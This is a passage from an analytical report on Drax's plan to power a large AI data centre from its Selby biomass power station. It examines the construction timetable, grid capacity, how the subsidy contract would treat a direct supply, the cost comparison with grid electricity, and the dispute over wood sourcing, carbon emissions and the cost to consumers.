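The faster timetable leaves nine months for construction and testing. Developers have occasionally worked at that speed, usually in existing buildings or with sections that arrive from a factory nearly complete. Using the old transformers would remove one of the longest waits. The partners could also order equipment and clear the site before making their final decisions, if they were willing to risk the money. With two separate buildings, they could open one first, and a data centre running at 40 or 50 MW in March 2028 might allow Drax to say it had met its target.

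Even then, the faster timetable leaves no time for a legal challenge. Opponents normally have six weeks after permission is granted to start one, and lenders often wait for that period to pass. If a court or the council decided that Phase 1 needed an EIA after all, the surveys and a new round of consultation could easily take another year. The timetable also depends on Radiant finding a tenant and NESO agreeing to the import capacity by June 2027.

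The full 100 MW is therefore unlikely to be ready in the first quarter of 2028. A better guess is 2029, when the subsidy contract would have about two years left.

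## From 2028: supplying the data centre directly from the power station

Phase 1 would not use the biomass units. In Phase 2, between 2028 and 2031, Drax wants those units to power a much larger set of computers directly, under a long-term contract. Phase 3 would extend the arrangement after March 2031, when the subsidy contract ends.

The calculations below assume that Phase 2 adds 500 MW to Phase 1, which is the more likely reading of Drax's descriptions. They take Phases 2 and 3 together as 1,100 MW. These sizes are consistent with the 1.2 GW that Drax (2026) gave for the finished data centre in its full-year results.

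### How much of the output a data centre would take

Running at full load all year, 500 MW of computers would use 4.38 TWh. Data centres usually draw somewhat less than their maximum, and at an average of 80% the computers would use 3.5 TWh. The table is based on full load.

| | TWh a year | Share of the 22.8 TWh maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 (500 MW) | 4.4 | 19% |
| Subsidised output | about 6 | 26% |
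| Subsidised output plus Phase 2 | 10.4 | 46% |
| A 1 GW data centre | 8.8 | 38% |
| Phases 2 and 3 (1,100 MW) | 9.6 | 42% |
| Actual output in 2023 | 11.5 | 50% |
| Actual output in 2025 | 15.0 | 66% |

Over a whole year, the power station could sell its full subsidised output, supply the data centre in Phase 2 and still generate less than it did in 2023.

Drax would still have to find a supplier for the extra 2.2 million tonnes of pellets a year, because it needs its southern US pellets for the subsidised output, and the outside supply it had lined up by September was also for the subsidy contract. Other producers could probably fill the gap, because the power station has recently been burning about 7 million tonnes a year, more than twice what the subsidised output will need. Gardiner told analysts in February that he expected a weak pellet market for the rest of the decade and hoped to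 buy some cargoes cheaply.

### A winter evening

The yearly totals don't show what happens in the hours that matter most to the grid. On a cold, still evening, Drax would want to run all four units at full power anyway, so every megawatt sent to the data centre would leave one fewer for everyone else. These figures use the contract's 645 MW per unit.

| | All four units running | One unit out of service |
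|---|---|---|
| Total output | 2,580 MW | 1,935 MW |
| Left for the grid after Phase 2 | 2,080 MW | 1,435 MW |
| Left for the grid after Phases 2 and 3 | 1,480 MW | 835 MW |

Phase 1 would take another 100 MW back out of the grid. If two units failed after Phase 3 had opened, only 190 MW would be left.

The 500 MW lost to the grid is about 1% of the country's winter peak demand. The country would be no worse off if the same computers would otherwise have drawn 500 MW from the grid at another British site. The grid would lose the power if they would otherwise have gone abroad or not been built. The loss would be smaller if the customer agreed to slow its computers down on the few evenings of the year when supply is tightest. Cutting their power use by 20% would free 100 MW.

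### Asking the government

Until March 2031, Drax needs consent for a direct supply, which could be up to 500 MW. Stan reports that the government and the LCCC would decide, considering value for consumers, energy security and sustainability.

Drax has to ask before supplying the data centre directly, probably because the government wanted control over a supply that takes away capacity consumers are paying to keep available. Drax can sell as much unsubsidised electricity as it likes on the market, but that electricity still goes to the grid.

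In February, Gardiner said the government would be "very much open" to the idea if Drax met certain criteria, according to MarketBeat's transcript. Drax's December 2025 update, however, described only a mechanism for making a request and gave no thresholds for the three considerations and no deadline for a decision.

Gardiner also said in February that the "data center carve-out" was probably the next thing to raise with ministers. In its July slides for investors, Drax still listed Phase 2 as subject to the government's agreement. Parliament may also take an interest. On 5 February a minister at the energy department wrote to the House of Lords Environment and Climate Change Committee about the contract (DESNZ, 2026).

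The value for consumers depends partly on when the power station generates. At 2,580 MW, it can produce its 6 TWh in about 2,330 hours, and Drax will choose the most expensive hours it can. With only 2,080 MW left for the grid, the same 6 TWh would take about 2,880 hours. Consumers would be paying for generation in about 550 extra hours, when electricity is cheaper and they need the power station less. Drax (2025) attributes the saving that Baringa predicted to needing less replacement capacity, less gas and fewer imports, all of which depend on how much power the station can send out at peak times.

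Consumers might get some money back through the gain share. If the power station earned £150 million a year under the contract, and Phase 2 added another £150 million in the final year only, the four-year average would rise to £187.5 million. Drax would then owe the LCCC about £33 million in total, assuming that data centre profits count. That is little compensation for the loss of 500 MW, so ministers might well ask for more.

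The contract's main penalty for breaking its sustainability rules may not apply to the data centre's electricity. According to Pocklington's summary, the contract requires all the wood to come from sustainable sources, up from 70% under the existing schemes, and cuts the limit on supply chain emissions by about a third. If Drax burns wood that breaks these rules, it can lose the subsidy on the electricity generated from that wood. Electricity for a data centre would presumably not be subsidised. The government could deal with this by making the same rules a condition of its consent.

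The request also becomes less important as time passes. If Phase 1 opens in 2029, the partners are unlikely to finish Phase 2 much before 2030, so consent would cover only about a year before the contract ends and Drax no longer needs the LCCC's agreement. A developer willing to start later could skip the request by opening Phase 2 in April 2031. Either way, several hundred megawatts of new buildings would need their own planning permission, and the council seems unlikely to excuse them from an environmental impact assessment.

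### What consent would do to the subsidy

Drax did not explain in its December update how the subsidy would work once a data centre was taking 500 MW. Pocklington's March 2025 summary doesn't mention a data centre. The subsidy could work in at least three ways, with very different results.

The simplest arrangement is to keep the two supplies separate. The data centre's electricity would earn no top-up and would not count towards any of the contract's limits. Drax could still sell 6 TWh with a subsidy, and would still have to produce the minimum of about 5 TWh that Argus Media reported. Doing this with only the remaining 2,080 MW would be demanding but possible.

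Alternatively, "carve-out" could mean that the LCCC removes 500 MW from the contract and applies the same percentages to the remaining capacity. The limit on subsidised output would fall from about 6 TWh to 4.8 TWh and the minimum to about 4 TWh. At a top-up of £74 per MWh, consumers would pay about £85 million a year less but would have less capacity to call on.

The third is to count the data centre's electricity as if Drax had sold it to the grid. The government would be foolish to agree to this. Between April and September the data centre would use 2.2 TWh, more than the entire summer allowance of 1.8 TWh. Over a full year Drax would receive the top-up on about 4 TWh of the data centre's electricity, so households would pay nearly £300 million through their bills towards a private customer's power.

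Even if Drax kept the supplies separate, an individual unit could struggle to meet its minimum output. Each unit has to produce at least 22% of its maximum every winter, or about 0.62 TWh. If Drax set one unit aside for the data centre, and that electricity didn't count towards the minimum, the unit would have only 145 MW to spare for the grid and would have to run at full power all winter to reach it. If a unit produces less than three-quarters of its minimum in more than one season, the LCCC can end the contract for that unit. Drax could avoid this by sharing the data centre's load among all four units, or it could ask for an exemption.

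A unit could still pass the contract's winter capacity test while feeding the data centre, provided the meter is at the generator and not where the site joins the grid. The value of the consent would depend on details like this.

### Running a flexible plant for a constant customer

Under the subsidy contract, Drax can earn money even when low prices lead it to switch the units off. Suppose it has already sold a megawatt-hour for a winter night at £77, but wind then brings the price down to £30. Drax can buy the electricity for £30, supply it to the customer and keep £47 without burning any pellets. It can then save the subsidised megawatt-hour for an evening when the price is higher.

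A data centre would need its 500 MW on windy nights too. One unit could supply this at 78% of full power, but a breakdown would cut off the whole supply. Running two units at half power would be safer. Together they would produce 645 MW, leaving 145 MW to sell. If one broke down, the other could take over the whole supply in ten minutes, assuming it could raise its output at the rate the original coal units were designed for.

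In its annual report, Drax (2026) describes the four units as independent of each other, so it could rotate them and maintain them one at a time. This would leave a fairly comfortable margin in Phase 2. To supply 1,100 MW, two units would have to run at 85% of full power continuously all year, and Drax would want a third kept warm in case of trouble.

Running the units constantly has some advantages for the grid. Starting a large boiler from cold takes hours and strains the metal as it heats up. Two units already running at half power could give the grid another 645 MW in about ten minutes, which makes them far more useful than two cold units on an evening when electricity is scarce. But they would also burn wood on nights when wind farms were producing more electricity than the country could use, which the government said in February 2025 the power station wouldn't do.

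### Why the data centre still needs the grid

The data centre would keep a grid connection as a backup. If a unit tripped, the grid would supply electricity immediately, and the computers would keep running while Drax brought up another unit. Without that connection, the data centre would need enough batteries and generators of its own to cover 500 MW.

Drax's 4 GW of grid access is Transmission Entry Capacity, according to a footnote in the July slides, which means it covers exports only. It therefore doesn't settle whether the site can have full backup from the grid. That would require import capacity of 500 MW for Phase 2 and 100 MW for Phase 1, rising to 1.2 GW when everything was finished. NESO would have to plan for the site needing all of it at once, perhaps on a cold evening when other power stations were also having problems.

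The sudden loss of one unit should be no worse for the grid than it is now. If a unit at full power was sending 500 MW to the data centre and 145 MW to the grid, then after a fault the grid would lose that 145 MW and have to supply the other 500 MW. The total is 645 MW, the same as if the unit had been sending everything to the grid. A newer risk is that the data centre could suddenly stop drawing power. Data centres often switch to batteries when they detect a disturbance, which would send an extra 500 MW to the grid without warning.

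NESO might offer cheaper backup that it could interrupt when supplies are tight. This would suit a customer training AI models better than one running a chatbot for millions of people.

### What direct supply saves

Gardiner's claim that direct supply would cost much less than grid electricity depends on avoiding charges that have little to do with generation. A business that buys through the grid pays network and balancing charges, plus levies that fund subsidies and the Capacity Market. The Renewables Obligation levy alone was about £33 per MWh in 2025–26. Electricity suppliers collect these levies from customers they serve through the public network, so a data centre on a private connection could avoid most of them if its supply qualified for an exemption.

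A rough comparison can start from a market price of £80 per MWh, the price at which Drax had sold its 2027 output by July. With the £33 levy and an assumed £40 for everything else, the data centre would pay £153 per MWh through the grid. If it still had to pay £10 for backup under a direct supply, it would save money at any price from Drax below £143.

Drax's own costs are less certain, but the subsidy contract allows a rough estimate. At about £165 per MWh in late 2026 prices, 6 TWh brings in £990 million a year. Drax expects to earn roughly £150 million of that (the middle of its range), so its costs must be around £840 million, or £140 per MWh. Pellets are the largest cost, at £90 per MWh assuming a delivered price of £180 a tonne. That leaves about £300 million a year for staff, maintenance and other costs that vary little with output.

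So Gardiner is right if he meant fuel costs. During the subsidy contract, the 6 TWh would already cover the fixed costs, so Drax could sell to a data centre at £125 per megawatt-hour and make £35, while the customer saved £18. This is the best case for direct supply, and it lasts only until March 2031.

The levies and other charges would keep Drax burning pellets even when electricity itself is cheaper than the fuel. On a windy night with electricity at £30, running the data centre from the grid would save £90 of fuel. But it would also bring back most of the £73 in levies and other charges, raising the cost of grid electricity to about £100.

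The saving should also shrink. Older stations will leave the Renewables Obligation from 2027, and the scheme closes completely in 2037. If the levy halved by the time Phase 3 opened, the most a customer could pay and still save money would fall from £143 to about £126. The government might also change the rules if it saw large users leaving the public network to avoid levies.

### After March 2031

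Once the subsidy ends, revenue from the data centre has to help cover the fixed costs as well. The next table uses the same assumptions and excludes sales to the grid.

| £ per MWh | Phase 2 only (500 MW) | Phases 2 and 3 (1,100 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 90 | 90 |
| Fixed costs of £300 million a year | 68 | 31 |
| Profit of £150 million a year | 34 | 16 |
| **Price needed** | **about 190** | **about 140** |

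At 500 MW, the price is far too high. Drax could lower it by closing two units. If that halved the fixed costs, the price would be nearer £160, which is still more than the customer would pay through the grid. At 1,100 MW, the plan is close to viable. Drax therefore probably can't keep the power station open with Phase 2 alone and would need Phase 3.

After the contract ends, Drax could enter the capacity that the data centre didn't use in the Capacity Market. According to an analyst on the call, Drax's February slides used an illustrative payment of £60 per kilowatt a year. That would be worth up to £89 million a year on the 1,480 MW left over from Phases 2 and 3. If Drax also ran the spare units for 500 hours at £150 per MWh, it would make about £44 million after fuel costs. Together, these would reduce the price the data centre had to pay by about £14 per MWh, to the £120s.

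Ordinary market sales alone would not be enough. By July, Drax had sold a small amount of its 2028 output at £70.50 per MWh, which wouldn't cover the assumed cost of fuel. The market price could also fall. Quartr's *Drax Group (DRX) Trading update summary* (2026) notes that the government will abolish Carbon Price Support, a tax on fossil fuels burned for power, from April 2028. The tax, which biomass plants don't pay, is £18 per tonne of carbon dioxide and adds about £7 per MWh to the cost of power from an efficient gas plant. Without it, gas plants can sell power for less, and a gas-fired generator built beside a rival data centre becomes cheaper to run.

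The government has also extended and increased the Electricity Generator Levy, a tax on low-carbon generators' income above a set price. Drax and its customer would want to know whether the levy would apply to income from a long private contract at £120 or more.

A customer that badly wanted the capacity might accept a high electricity price. An extra £30 per MWh would cost a 500 MW data centre about £130 million a year. That would add less than 5% to the cost of owning and running a site of that size, which is around £2.9 billion a year on the earlier estimate for Phase 1. A customer might well pay that to open two years sooner, but would have less reason to pay it by the mid-2030s, when other sites have their connections.

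The length of the contract matters as much as the price. The units are old, and somebody would have to pay to keep them running. If Drax spent £500 million on replacing equipment, recovering it over five years of supplying 1,100 MW would add about £10 to each megawatt-hour before interest, compared with about £3.50 over 15 years. Pellet producers and shipping companies would also give better terms for a longer commitment. Drax would probably want at least 10 to 15 years, the same length as its battery agreements, and preferably a fixed yearly payment for the capacity with a separate charge for the electricity. Without the fixed payment, its income would fall whenever the computers were idle, even though it would still have to cover most of its fixed costs.

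The two sides would also have to decide who bears the risk of changes in the price of wood, which has already hurt Drax in Canada. Drax could ask the customer to accept a price that follows the cost of pellets and the dollar exchange rate. Most technology companies would prefer a fixed price, and many will want the freedom to leave after about five years, when their first chips are worn out or obsolete. If a customer that took all 1,100 MW left in 2036, Drax would still have the same four units, by then five years older, but no subsidy to replace the lost income.

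## The dispute over wood, carbon and the cost to consumers

In Phases 2 and 3, the power station would burn millions of tonnes of wood a year for a private customer. Most of the opposition to the data centre is about that wood and whether households would lose out if the station's electricity went to the data centre instead of the grid. These objections are much weaker against Phase 1, which would run on grid electricity. Byline Times' *Keir Starmer's Government Allows UK's Biggest Polluter to Power AI* (2026) wrongly reported that the first 100 MW would bypass the grid.

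### Why the chimney counts as zero

According to Biofuelwatch's *Open Letter to data centre companies* (2026), the power station emitted about 14 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, more than any other site in the UK. It generated 15.0 TWh that year, so each megawatt-hour released about 0.93 tonnes, compared with about 0.39 tonnes for an efficient gas plant. Drax's own data lead to a similar total. The company reported an average of 1.80 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of pellets for 2013–19, a figure used in Chatham House (2021). At that rate, the 7.5 million tonnes of pellets the station burned in 2025 would have released 13.5 million tonnes.

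Britain's official accounts record none of this as an energy emission. The rule comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. When someone fells a tree in Mississippi, the United States is supposed to record the lost carbon in its land-use figures. If Britain recorded the same carbon again when the wood burned, the world total would include it twice. Drax made this argument to a parliamentary committee and added that it has no part in setting the rule. Biofuelwatch and Stop Burning Trees (2026) quote Drax's evidence and answer it line by line.

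The rule is a sensible way to decide which country reports the carbon, but it doesn't show that burning wood is harmless. The campaigners point out that the IPCC does not assume bioenergy is carbon neutral. In a leaflet about the new subsidy contract, Drax cites the IPCC and adds that biomass is low carbon because its source keeps growing and reabsorbing carbon dioxide. The accounting rule can't show whether forests do this.

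Critics call the zero rating a loophole, and it does rely on other countries to count emissions that the power station pays nothing for. About three-quarters of the station's pellets come from the United States, which has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement on climate change. If the US stopped publishing full figures for its forests, the carbon might not appear in any country's accounts.

### How long a forest takes to recover

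Burning a tree releases in minutes the carbon it took decades to absorb. Researchers use "payback time" to mean how long regrowth takes to leave the atmosphere no worse off than if the generator had used another fuel. Biofuelwatch and Stop Burning Trees cite a 2018 study by Sterman, Siegel and Rooney-Varga, which put the payback time at 44 to 104 years when wood replaces coal and the forest grows back fully.

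Britain no longer has any coal power stations, so comparing wood with coal makes wood look better than it should. For each megawatt-hour from the power station, regrowing trees would have to absorb 0.54 tonnes of carbon dioxide to match gas, and almost the whole 0.93 tonnes to match a wind farm.

The payback time also depends on what goes into the pellets. Sawdust would rot or burn within a few years anyway, so using it as fuel adds little carbon to the air, whereas a healthy tree might have stood and stored its carbon for another 50 years. Drax says it uses sawdust, branches, off-cuts and low-grade roundwood, while campaigners have watched trucks deliver whole logs to pellet mills in the southern US. Both accounts can be true, because low-grade roundwood consists of whole logs that sawmills don't want.

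Thinnings, the smaller trees that owners remove to give the rest more room, are harder to classify. Lord Whitehead, an energy minister, told Parliament in December 2025 that the government had seen no evidence of the bioenergy industry driving decisions about harvesting. However, a peer-reviewed study by Buchholz, Gunn and Sharma in 2021 provides some evidence from around three of Drax's mills in Mississippi and Louisiana. They surveyed forest experts within 80 km of the mills, who said that small private owners would mostly leave their pine plantations unthinned if nobody bought wood for pellets. The researchers found that the forests would hold less carbon with thinning than without it for at least 40 years.

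Campaign groups funded some of the research on this subject. For example, Spatial Informatics Group's *Biomass Factsheet* (2024) summarises a study of Drax's US mills that the Southern Environmental Law Center and the National Wildlife Federation commissioned. But a survey of people who know the local forests is still better evidence about those mills than a general statement that pellets use up waste.

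Drax prefers to look at whole regions, and told Parliament in earlier evidence that the volume of timber growing in the US South had risen continually since 1953. That growth is relevant, but a forest can gain carbon and still hold less than it would have without the pellet mills. Biofuelwatch's *Drax* (2026) estimates that the region has also lost around 15 million hectares of natural forest since 1953 and gained about 17 million hectares of pine plantation.

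The campaigners' regional evidence also has gaps. They note that the carbon sinks in six southern states have shrunk since 2015, but a shrinking sink can still absorb carbon, only more slowly. They have more direct evidence from Estonia and Latvia, where the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, found that forests within 60 km of eight mills held less carbon in 2022 than in 2015. Drax called the method "flawed", according to BusinessGreen's *Drax publishes biomass supply data in bid to address sustainability concerns*.

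Carbon capture might not settle the argument either. Buchholz and Pritchard modelled capturing 90% of the carbon dioxide from all four units. They estimated that until about 2053 the atmosphere would still contain more of the gas than it would without the scheme, because of the effect on American forests.

### The estimate of 8.6 million tonnes

The best-known figures about the data centre come from NRDC. In its Action Network letter against the project, the Stop Burning Trees Coalition quotes them as 4.9 million tonnes of wood a year and an "additional 8.6 million tonnes of carbon". The letter doesn't include the method used to calculate them, but they are easy to check.

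"Carbon" here must mean carbon dioxide, because burning 8.6 million tonnes of pure carbon would produce over 31 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than twice what the whole power station emits. "Wood" almost certainly means pellets, because the two figures work out to 1.76 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of wood, very close to the average Drax reported. Freshly cut wood weighs about twice as much as the pellets it makes, so loggers would have to fell nearly 10 million tonnes.

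The table compares NRDC's figures with what the power station would burn and emit at its 2025 rates to supply 1 GW for a year (8.76 TWh).

| 1 GW for a year | NRDC | At 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Pellets | 4.9 million tonnes | 4.4 million tonnes |
| Carbon dioxide | 8.6 million tonnes | 8.2 million tonnes |
| Carbon dioxide per MWh | 0.98 tonnes | 0.93 tonnes |

NRDC may have assumed a data centre slightly larger than 1 GW, or less efficient generation. Its carbon figure is only 5% higher and is a fair estimate for a data centre at full load. At an average load of 80%, the 2025 rate gives about 6.5 million tonnes.

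Byline Times gave a lower estimate, expecting the station's emissions to halve to 6.6 million tonnes under the new subsidy and then rise to around 11 million with the data centre. That increase of 4.4 million tonnes would fit Phase 2 better than the 1 GW given in the article. With 1 GW of computers and the full subsidised output, the station would emit about 13.8 million tonnes, nearly the same as in 2025.

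### When the emissions would be additional

It is harder to say whether the 8.6 million tonnes would be "additional". That depends on what the biomass units would do without the data centre, and on whether the same computers would run somewhere else. These are the yearly effects of a 1 GW data centre, using the 2025 rate for wood and assuming that gas fills any gap on the grid:

| Without the data centre at Drax | Carbon dioxide released | UK official accounts |
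|---|---|---|
| The units are idle and nobody builds the computers | +8.2 million tonnes | no change |
| The units are idle and the computers use gas power elsewhere in Britain | +4.8 million tonnes | −3.4 million tonnes |
| The units sell the same electricity to the grid and nobody builds the computers | +3.4 million tonnes | +3.4 million tonnes |
| The units sell the same electricity to the grid and the computers use it elsewhere in Britain | no change | no change |

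The figures leave out forest regrowth and the fuel that ships and pellet mills use. If the computers would otherwise have run on new wind and solar power, the result is the same as in the first row.

Drax could argue for the last two rows. Its contract does not limit unsubsidised generation, and the 27% "operating limit" that Byline Times describes applies only to subsidised output. But at the prices Drax has been getting for 2027 and 2028, unsubsidised electricity would usually earn less than the pellets cost, so the units would mostly be idle. The first two rows are therefore more realistic, and the data centre would add between 4.8 and 8.2 million tonnes a year.

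If the power station would otherwise close in 2031, the data centre would also be responsible for whatever the units burned for the grid afterwards. Running the spare capacity for 500 hours a year would add about 0.7 million tonnes, although it would replace some gas at peak times.

In the second row, moving computers from gas power to wood would put more carbon dioxide into the air but reduce Britain's official emissions figure by 3.4 million tonnes, which gives ministers an awkward incentive.

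Phase 1 would burn no extra wood directly, but if gas plants supplied all its electricity, they would emit about 0.34 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be 'hundreds of times' higher* reports a government analysis in which 11.2 GW of AI computing emits at most 0.142 million tonnes by 2035. A single 100 MW site running on gas would emit more than twice that, so the government must have assumed that almost all the electricity would be clean.

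### What regulators and reporters found about the pellets

Most past disputes over Drax's wood concern Canada. A BBC *Panorama* investigation in 2022 found that the company was using wood from primary forest (forest that has never been logged) in British Columbia. Drax replied that one forest couldn't count as primary because it was near a logging road. In October 2023 the company stopped taking wood for the power station directly from old-growth areas in the province, according to a written answer to Parliament. The BBC reported further problems in 2024 and 2025, and the campaign group Stand.earth says old-growth wood was still reaching Drax's Canadian mills in 2024 and probably in 2025.

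Official inquiries have been less damaging than the news reports, though not harmless:

- **Ofgem** found in 2024 that Drax had submitted inaccurate data about its pellets, and Drax agreed to pay £25 million. The regulator did not find that Drax had misreported deliberately or received certificates it wasn't entitled to. An independent auditor then began reviewing its supply chain worldwide.
- **Parliament's Public Accounts Committee** warned in April 2025 that generators might be "marking their own homework". It said neither Ofgem nor the energy department had a clear picture of how well they were meeting the rules.
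- **The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)**, which polices what listed companies tell investors, opened an investigation in August 2025 into Drax's statements about its wood between January 2022 and March 2024. Drax's *Closure of Investigation by the FCA* announced on 18 June 2026 that the regulator would take no action.

The FCA's decision to close its investigation is good news for Drax, and campaign material that still describes the investigation as open is out of date. Biomass Magazine's *FCA closes Drax investigation, takes no additional action* reports that the regulator found no evidence to justify going further. However, the investigation concerned what Drax told investors, not whether the wood came from suitable forests.

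Biofuelwatch acknowledges that using old-growth wood does not in itself breach current UK rules. Lord Whitehead explained that some countries allow logging in old-growth areas for reasons such as fire prevention. Drax could therefore report that it met the rules while burning wood that most people would expect the rules to exclude.

Canadian wood should also matter less from 2027, when Drax plans to stop burning pellets from its own Canadian mills. Biofuelwatch puts Canada's share of the 2025 supply at 12% in its letter and about 25% in its report. The lower figure must be closer, since the US supplied 75% and the Baltic states 12%. A data centre would therefore depend mostly on wood from the American South, where the dispute is over plantations, thinning and clearcutting hardwood forests.

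### The 2027 rules, and whether they cover a data centre

The new subsidy contract requires all the wood to be sustainable and rules out payment for wood taken directly from primary or old-growth forest, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Drax Group*. Auditors will have to give a higher level of assurance, and Drax will have to report on each pellet mill separately. Drax welcomes the changes and says all its wood has met the sustainability criteria for the past five years.

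The campaigners doubt that the rules will change much. Drax can still rely on the Sustainable Biomass Program, a certification scheme that the industry set up. Drax executives have served on its board. The scheme tests whether forests keep their carbon over "the long term", which it defines as several harvest cycles of 20 to 100 years each, so a forest could lose carbon for decades and still pass.

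The new limit on supply chain emissions may also require no cut from Drax. It is about 132 kg of carbon dioxide per MWh, compared with 180 kg now and 200 kg until March 2025. Drax says its emissions in 2024 were less than half the threshold at the time, which would put them below the new limit already. None of these limits counts the carbon dioxide from burning the wood.

Biofuelwatch campaigners Ernsting and Palgrave (2025) argued in *Burning trees to power AI, really?* that the wood for a data centre would be "entirely unregulated" without new legislation, because it would need no subsidy. Energy minister Michael Shanks contradicted this in January 2026, saying that Drax must meet the new criteria for its generation, including the requirement for 100% sustainable wood, "regardless of the supply arrangements" (Parallel Parliament, *Drax Power*, 2026).

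Shanks is right that the rules would apply, but enforcing them could be difficult. When Byline Times asked the energy department how it would monitor the standards, a spokesperson replied that it would pay "not a penny of subsidy" for anything less than sustainable wood. Withholding subsidy would have little effect on electricity that earns none. Ernsting and Palgrave's warning becomes much more convincing after March 2031, when the contract ends. A 15-year data centre contract would run mostly in that period, when only new legislation or the customer's own terms would impose similar standards.

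### Communities near the pellet mills

People near the American mills complain about air pollution, dust and noise. Biofuelwatch cites research finding that pellet mills in the southern US are 50% more likely to be in "environmental justice" communities, which are mostly non-white and often poor. By the start of 2026, Land and Climate Review had counted over 18,000 breaches of environmental limits by Drax in the US, about 6,000 of them in Louisiana. Drax has also paid $2.725 million in fines in Mississippi for breaching its permits.

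The number of breaches doesn't show how serious each one was or how many people it affected. The fines are harder to dismiss because state regulators imposed them. Earthjustice's *The Long Shadow of Drax, a Power Company Masquerading as Green* reports that Drax was also fined in Washington State after it began building its Longview plant without a final permit. Drax's leaflet on the subsidy contract defends shipping pellets from North America by describing well-managed forests and cleaner transport, but it doesn't mention pollution from the mills.

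The data centre matters to these communities because a long supply contract would keep Drax's mills busy after the subsidy ends in 2031. Before then, much of the extra wood for Phase 2 could come from other companies' mills in the same region.

### Bills and security of supply

The government's reason for subsidising the power station was to maintain the electricity supply and protect bills from volatile gas prices. Ernsting and Palgrave asked how devoting up to half of the station to a data centre could be consistent with that. Gardiner answers, in remarks quoted by Stan, that the data centre would use spare capacity and keep the station open.

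Both sides are right, but about different hours of the year. Drax doesn't need the units for its subsidised output for 6,430 hours a year. They would otherwise be idle for most of that time, so using them to supply 500 MW of computers would take nothing from the grid. During the other 2,330 hours, when electricity is most expensive, supplying the computers would take about 1.2 TWh a year from the grid. Gas plants would probably replace much of that electricity, and prices would rise slightly.

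A data centre elsewhere in Britain would put more strain on the grid, because it would need 500 MW from it in all 8,760 hours of the year, but it would help pay the levies on electricity bills. At the 2025–26 rate, a 500 MW customer would pay about £145 million a year for the Renewables Obligation levy alone. If a direct supply avoided the levy, other customers would have to cover that share, although it should be much smaller by the time Phase 2 opens.

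In a letter to data centre companies, Biofuelwatch interprets the subsidy contract as keeping all 2.6 GW available to the grid, which would let the grid operator interrupt a direct supply. This would be a serious risk for the customer but might not help households much. If the data centre switched to its grid connection, the grid would receive 500 MW from the power station but have to supply the same amount to the computers. Other users would benefit only if the computers slowed down or ran on their own backup power.

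The two sides also disagree about imports. Drax says the subsidy contract makes Britain less dependent on foreign gas and electricity, and that the consumer savings Baringa predicted would rise to £2.5–4 billion if gas prices spiked as they did in 2022. Biofuelwatch and Stop Burning Trees reply that the power station depends on one country for most of its wood. Pellets are easy to store, however, and the site's four main domes hold 80,000 tonnes each, according to Harrison-Broninski, together enough to run all four units at full power for about ten days. Powering a 1 GW data centre would take 12,000 tonnes a day, so in a long supply interruption it would compete with the grid for the stored pellets.

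Keeping the station open is a benefit only if Britain still needs it. The Climate Change Committee, which advises the government, opposes extending contracts for large biomass plants to run at high output without carbon capture after 2027. A 1 GW data centre would keep the power station running about as much as it does today. Pippa Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Byline Times that such projects could "lock in" demand for wood-fired power. Gardiner, who hopes the station will last another 50 years, presents the same outcome as an advantage.

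Heylings and the Labour MP Alex Sobel want data centres to use wind, solar or other renewable power instead. That would avoid the carbon from burning wood, but wind and solar farms would need storage or backup to run computers around the clock. A new site would also need a grid connection. The Conservative MP Sir Roger Gale does not object to Drax moving into AI, provided its power is "genuinely clean".

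### The campaign against the partnership

Campaigners have changed targets as the project has developed. The Stop Burning Trees Coalition's petition, *Stop Drax, Stop Dirty Data Centres!*, opposed the data centre in general. In May 2026, 78 organisations, including the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds and Friends of the Earth, wrote to data centre operators and investors asking them not to work with Drax. Besides making an environmental case, they argued that the electricity would be expensive, because they knew of no biomass power station that ran without subsidy.

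After the November announcement, the coalition launched "Stop Drax's Dirty Data Centre", a campaign asking supporters to write to the leaders of Brookfield, Radiant and Qai. On the campaign's letter page, the coalition claims some of the credit for defeating the AI Growth Zone application and says Drax has now turned to the private sector. It also says Brookfield has faced accusations of deforestation and human rights abuses in four unnamed countries, and contrasts these accusations with the firm's promise to limit its environmental impact. The page includes no reply from the three companies.

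Biofuelwatch's *Drax and Data Centres* (2026) says the group will also campaign closer to Selby by opposing planning applications, working with lawyers and supporting moratoriums on new data centres. A student campaigner told Harrison-Broninski that the police presence at a university event about Drax in April was "really shocking", and Merry Dickinson of the coalition accused officers of repeatedly intimidating local critics.

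Letters alone are unlikely to make Brookfield withdraw from a project it has just announced. Radiant's future customers may be easier to persuade. They have not signed contracts, many have public climate targets, and most could rent computers in a data centre that isn't powered by burning wood.
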